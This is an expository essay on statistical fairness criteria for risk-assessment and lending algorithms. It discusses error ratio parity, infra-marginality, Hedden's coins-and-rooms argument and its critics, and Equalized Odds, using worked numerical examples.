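Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that precision and calibration tell a decision-maker what to believe about someone, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. In one of her examples, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. She should acquit John if he is on trial for a crime, but find him liable if Bill is suing him. Her belief is the same in both cases, but convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one, while the two possible mistakes in a civil case are about equally bad.

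How a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake is therefore part of how it treats people. A court that convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, would plainly discriminate. Hellman suggests looking for such a double standard by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. She calls equality of these ratios error ratio parity. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. For the judge, it is 1 in group 1 and 0.12 in group 2, as though wrongly detaining someone in group 1 mattered less.

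Error ratio parity is weaker than Equalized Odds. A tool with both error rates at 0.10 in one group and 0.40 in the other would satisfy error ratio parity but not Equalized Odds, so Hellman's argument doesn't directly support equal error rates.

Hellman also denies that unequal ratios of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals prove unfairness. Suppose a court follows William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and so counts a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. It should convict when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Hellman points out that the resulting errors depend on whom the police arrest. If they arrest the first 100 people they meet, the court should convict hardly anyone. If they arrest people only on strong evidence, the court will convict many more and make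 the two kinds of mistake in different proportions, even though it applies the same standard.

### Infra-marginality

For this point, Hellman cites Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which makes it a general objection to comparing error rates. Suppose the judge used a tool that put every defendant's risk of reoffending at either 0.8 or 0.2, with scores calibrated in both groups, and detained everyone above 0.5.

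| | Risk of 0.8, all detained | Risk of 0.2, all released |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 50 people: 40 would reoffend, 10 would not | 50 people: 10 would reoffend, 40 would not |
| **Group 2** | 20 people: 16 would reoffend, 4 would not | 80 people: 16 would reoffend, 64 would not |

These are the same decisions as before, and the judge has treated defendants of equal risk equally. Each decision had a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the defendant's group. The error rates differ because group 1 has more high-risk members, so more of its harmless members look dangerous on the available evidence.

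Marginal cases are people close to the threshold, whose treatment would change if the judge became slightly stricter or more lenient. Error rates also include everyone further from the threshold, so they depend on how many clear cases a group contains. This problem, known as infra-marginality, can make a gap appear or disappear without any change in how the judge treats anyone. If police brought in another 100 people from group 1 who posed no risk, and the judge released them all, the group's FPR would fall from 0.20 to 10/150, or 0.07, even though the same ten harmless people would still be in detention.

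Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a judge should detain someone when the chance of a crime exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. The threshold is 0.5 if preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs. Using different thresholds for different groups would mean detaining or releasing some people when weighing cost against value favors the opposite decision. Patty and Penn likewise equate discrimination in hiring with using different thresholds. By that standard the judge doesn't discriminate, even though harmless people in group 1 are more likely to be detained.

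Equalizing the FPRs would require the judge to treat people with the same risk differently. The judge could raise group 2's FPR to 0.20 by detaining 12 of its 80 low-risk defendants, about ten of whom would not have reoffended. Or the judge could lower group 1's FPR to 0.06 by releasing about 35 of its 50 high-risk defendants, about 28 of whom would reoffend. The harm from uncertainty would then fall on harmless defendants in group 2 or on the victims of the additional crimes.

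Many of those victims might belong to group 1. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detaining dangerous people mostly benefits those people's own communities. If the harms and benefits of detention stay within a community and are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. This doesn't fully answer the complaint of a harmless defendant who is detained for other people's safety. Hellman separates the two questions, and her argument concerns only the people whom the algorithm scores.

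Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single threshold isn't always right. For instance, if detaining Black defendants did more social harm than detaining white defendants, a judge might have reason to use a higher threshold for Black defendants. Thresholds set according to this difference in harm would not necessarily produce equal error rates.

### Precision has the same problem

In the judge's case, precision is 0.80 in both groups only because the score has just two values. With more values, a single threshold can produce unequal precision, as the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 showed. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend their objection to every statistic an auditor can calculate from a confusion matrix, including the selection rate.

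Precision can even make the wrong group look disadvantaged. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, but the scores underestimate how likely members of group 2 are to repay.

| | Borrowers at exactly 600 | Borrowers well above 600 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 10, of whom 5 repay | 40, of whom 36 repay | 41/50 = 0.82 |
| **Group 2** | 40, of whom 28 repay | 10, of whom 8 repay | 36/50 = 0.72 |

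The lender demands a 70% chance of repayment from group 2 and only 50% from group 1, yet an auditor comparing precision would conclude that it is more lenient with group 2. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) recounts that the legal scholar Ian Ayres warned against such inferences from average outcomes. The paper defines a classifier as "marginal outcome fair" if people exactly at the threshold have the same average outcome in every group. This lender does not meet the definition, because the repayment rates at the threshold are 50% for group 1 and 70% for group 2.

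This check tests for unfair treatment more directly than a comparison of averages, but it requires the scores as well as the decisions. It also depends on people at or near the threshold. There may be few of them, so an auditor may need to estimate their repayment rate from people with similar scores.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates don't track anything about fairness. In his example, students are graded in different sections of a course. A higher rate of mistaken grades in one section gives a student no reason to prefer another if the same work would get the same grade there.

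In the judge example, the argument is that the judge would detain a defendant with a risk of 0.8 and release one with a risk of 0.2, whichever group they belonged to, so nobody in group 1 would gain from moving to group 2. Long contrasts risk assessment with a lottery in which the judge picks harmless people for detention at random, with a 20% chance for group 1 and a 6% chance for group 2. A group's FPR would then be each harmless member's own chance of wrongful detention, and members of group 1 would have an obvious complaint.

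The argument assumes that a person's record would stay the same if their group changed. That is true of course sections, but often not of race or sex. If police patrol group 1's neighborhoods more heavily and the tool counts previous arrests, a harmless person in group 1 might have received a lower score of 0.2 in group 2, and so has a reason to prefer being in group 2. Their complaint is about the policing and the tool's reliance on arrests, and the gap in FPR is at most a symptom. Long's view allows for this, since he accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly.

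### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the measures against an algorithm that he thinks nobody could call unfair. Each person receives a random coin, labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict better, and the algorithm doesn't use the room.

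In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the share of coins landing heads in each group exactly matches the label.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** (heads) | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| **Selection rate** (predicted heads) | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
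| **False positive rate** | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| **False negative rate** | 1/10 = 0.10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| **Precision** | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| **False omission rate** | 1/8 = 0.13 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| **Accuracy** | 16/20 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

The algorithm fails Demographic Parity, Equal Opportunity, Equalized Odds, Predictive Parity and error ratio parity, even though the base rates are equal. It has to make more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. It satisfies only one of the 11 criteria Hedden considers, calibration within groups, which it can't violate because each score is the coin's true chance of heads. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, violating them doesn't make a prediction even slightly unfair.

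He also gives an argument for calibration. If the same score meant a different chance of heads in each room, the algorithm would seem to be treating people differently because of their room. He doesn't think calibration is sufficient, since fairness may also depend on how an algorithm works internally.

One objection is that predictions about coins can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. Hedden replies that an organizer could attach payoffs to the predictions without making them unfair to the people in either room.

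The example shows that a gap can arise without unfairness, which is enough for Hedden's argument. But it provides little evidence about how often this happens. If someone divided these 40 people into two rooms of 20 at random, the chance of getting exactly these people in room A would be about 1 in 138 billion. Random assignment gives large groups similar mixes of coins and therefore similar error rates. A large gap across thousands of defendants therefore suggests that group membership is related to something in the data or the decisions, though not necessarily to anything unfair. Hedden also says that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk.

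### Replies to Hedden

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They reject the inference from coins to people because the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a risk score usually describes what happened to other people with similar records. They regard this difference as morally important, so a measure that is unnecessary for fair predictions about coins could still be necessary for fair predictions about people.

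Hedden had partly anticipated this. In a second version of his example, the algorithm predicts ordinary behavior, such as loan default, from any features. Its scores match each person's true probability, and people are again assigned to rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between rooms, and the algorithm still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This version answers the objection that people aren't random devices, but it doesn't address the fact, which Hedden acknowledges, that race and sex, unlike a room, can affect a person's record. His argument shows that equal error rates aren't necessary for fairness in every case. His critics can accept this and still say that they are necessary for a narrower class of predictions, but they then have to identify that class and explain why the measure matters there.

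Others reply by questioning the special status of calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is discriminatory only in some decisions. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. In a similar example from Hellman, a professor sets an exam that reflects women's knowledge more accurately than men's. If the extra errors are good grades for unprepared men, well-prepared students of both sexes lose the chance to stand out, so well-prepared men can't complain that they are treated worse than well-prepared women.

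The same calibrated score can also correspond to different risks, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Broward County, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. A tool could be calibrated by race and still overstate the risk for women of every race. Requiring calibration within every possible group would demand perfect prediction, because one such group is everyone who will reoffend, and for them any predicted probability below 1 is too low.

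In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) question whether scores need to meet a requirement as strong as calibration. They propose a weaker condition, called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which is compatible with Equalized Odds even in nontrivial cases. Someone who accepted Spanning in place of calibration would no longer have to reject equal error rates because they conflict with calibration, but would still need a reason to think equal error rates matter.

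### Identical statistics, different treatment

The judge could also have held the two groups to different standards. Suppose that of the 80 people released in group 2, 20 had a risk of 0.8 and 60 had no risk. Sixteen of the 80 would still reoffend, so the confusion matrix would be unchanged. But the judge would have released 20 people in group 2 whose risk was high enough for detention in group 1. A test that uses only recorded outcomes, decisions and groups can't distinguish this double standard from a single threshold.

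An auditor who could see the risk scores would notice it. But even scores may not be enough. Hardt and colleagues gave the two scoring systems mentioned earlier identical statistics, although one resembles profiling by group and the other relies on wealth. In both, the groups are equally large, and 88% of group 1 and 12% of group 2 repay their loans.

In the first system, the lender sees each applicant's financial record. In both groups, records average 1 among people who will repay and −1 among people who won't, with normally distributed noise. Because group membership also predicts repayment, the most accurate score adds 1 to each record in group 1 and subtracts 1 from each record in group 2. In the second system, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth.

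The table compares two applicants who both have a score of 0.5.

| | Applicant from group 1 | Applicant from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of repaying, both systems** | 73% | 73% |
| **First system: financial record** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Second system: wealth** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score adjusted for Equalized Odds, both systems** | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the first system, the applicant from group 2 needed a much better record to get the same score. In the second, the two applicants are equally wealthy. Yet under either system, if the lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, the TPR is 0.98 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2, and the FPR is 0.50 in group 1 and 0.02 in group 2.

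Correcting the scores to satisfy Equalized Odds also means something different in each system. In the first, it removes the adjustment for group, leaving only the financial record. In the second, it subtracts 1 from the wealth of everyone in group 1 and adds 1 to the wealth of everyone in group 2. Two people with the same wealth and the same chance of repaying then get different scores because of their group. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action.

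Calibration doesn't identify the profiling either. The most accurate score is calibrated in both systems, including the one that adds or subtracts points based on group. The financial record alone isn't calibrated, because applicants with a record of 0.5 have a 95% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 27% chance in group 2. Hedden discusses a similar conflict in which coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. The algorithm must then use the room to be calibrated. He would be inclined to drop the requirement to ignore group membership, but someone who objects to profiling could drop calibration instead.

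Seeing all the features might not help. A dataset could contain group, financial record and wealth, with wealth always equal to the record plus or minus 1, and both explanations would fit it. To choose between them, an auditor has to know what the features mean and what causes what. Statistics on outcomes, decisions and groups can't show whether a lender relied on group membership, whether it used legitimate features, whether it held everyone to the same standard, or whether the outcome data are faulty.

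### Gaps as evidence

Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure to find concerns that need further investigation. They don't regard satisfying or violating it as proof either way. Hellman takes a similar view of error ratios, and Hedden accepts that violations may be some evidence of unfairness.

Corbett-Davies and Goel criticize calibration with an example that also shows why error rates are useful evidence. In redlining, a bank avoids minority borrowers by judging them on their neighborhood. Suppose two groups each have 30 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 30 with a 30% chance, and the bank lends to anyone above 70%. For group 1, it checks credit histories and approves the 30 applicants with a 90% chance. For group 2, it looks only at the neighborhood, gives all 60 applicants the average score of 60%, and refuses them all.

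The bank's scores are calibrated in both groups, and it uses one threshold, but the TPR is 27/36, or 0.75, in group 1 and zero in group 2. The gap comes from information the bank chose not to collect. This limits the defence that the bank treated equal risks equally, because estimated risk depends on which facts the decision-maker collects. Corbett-Davies and Goel would also condemn this bank, since they want risk estimates to be as accurate as possible, and they note that inexperienced designers can cause the same harm by accident. An auditor who ignored error rates because of infra-marginality might never ask about the credit histories.

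An auditor can start by calculating the gap that the scores would produce on their own. In the judge's case, calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5 would produce FPRs of 0.20 and 0.06, exactly what the auditor observes. If the observed gap is much larger than the calculated one, the auditor should look for miscalibrated scores or a double standard. If the two match, the remaining questions are why the groups' scores differ and whether better information would separate harmless from dangerous people more accurately.

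Hellman gives two reasons to pursue the first of these questions when the group has suffered discrimination. The data may be inaccurate, and errors do enough harm to justify spending more on checking the data. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no factual error, but it uses a wrong done to them as grounds for burdening them further. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

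A critic could reply that the difference in base rates already gives an auditor both reasons, so the error rates add nothing. Hellman answers that unequal errors show how the difference affects people. That seems right, because base rates don't show how many harmless people a judge detains, and an auditor with limited time has more reason to investigate when that number is large. Matching error rates don't make an investigation unnecessary, though, since faulty labels can hide a real difference.

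Finding an injustice behind a gap also doesn't settle whether to change the algorithm. Hedden compares the choice to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax, which would reduce both traffic and inequality. Similarly, a government might keep an accurate risk tool and change its policing, or use different thresholds for detention. Hedden recognizes that a tool's designers often can't make such changes, and thinks there is then sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm because of the harm it does.
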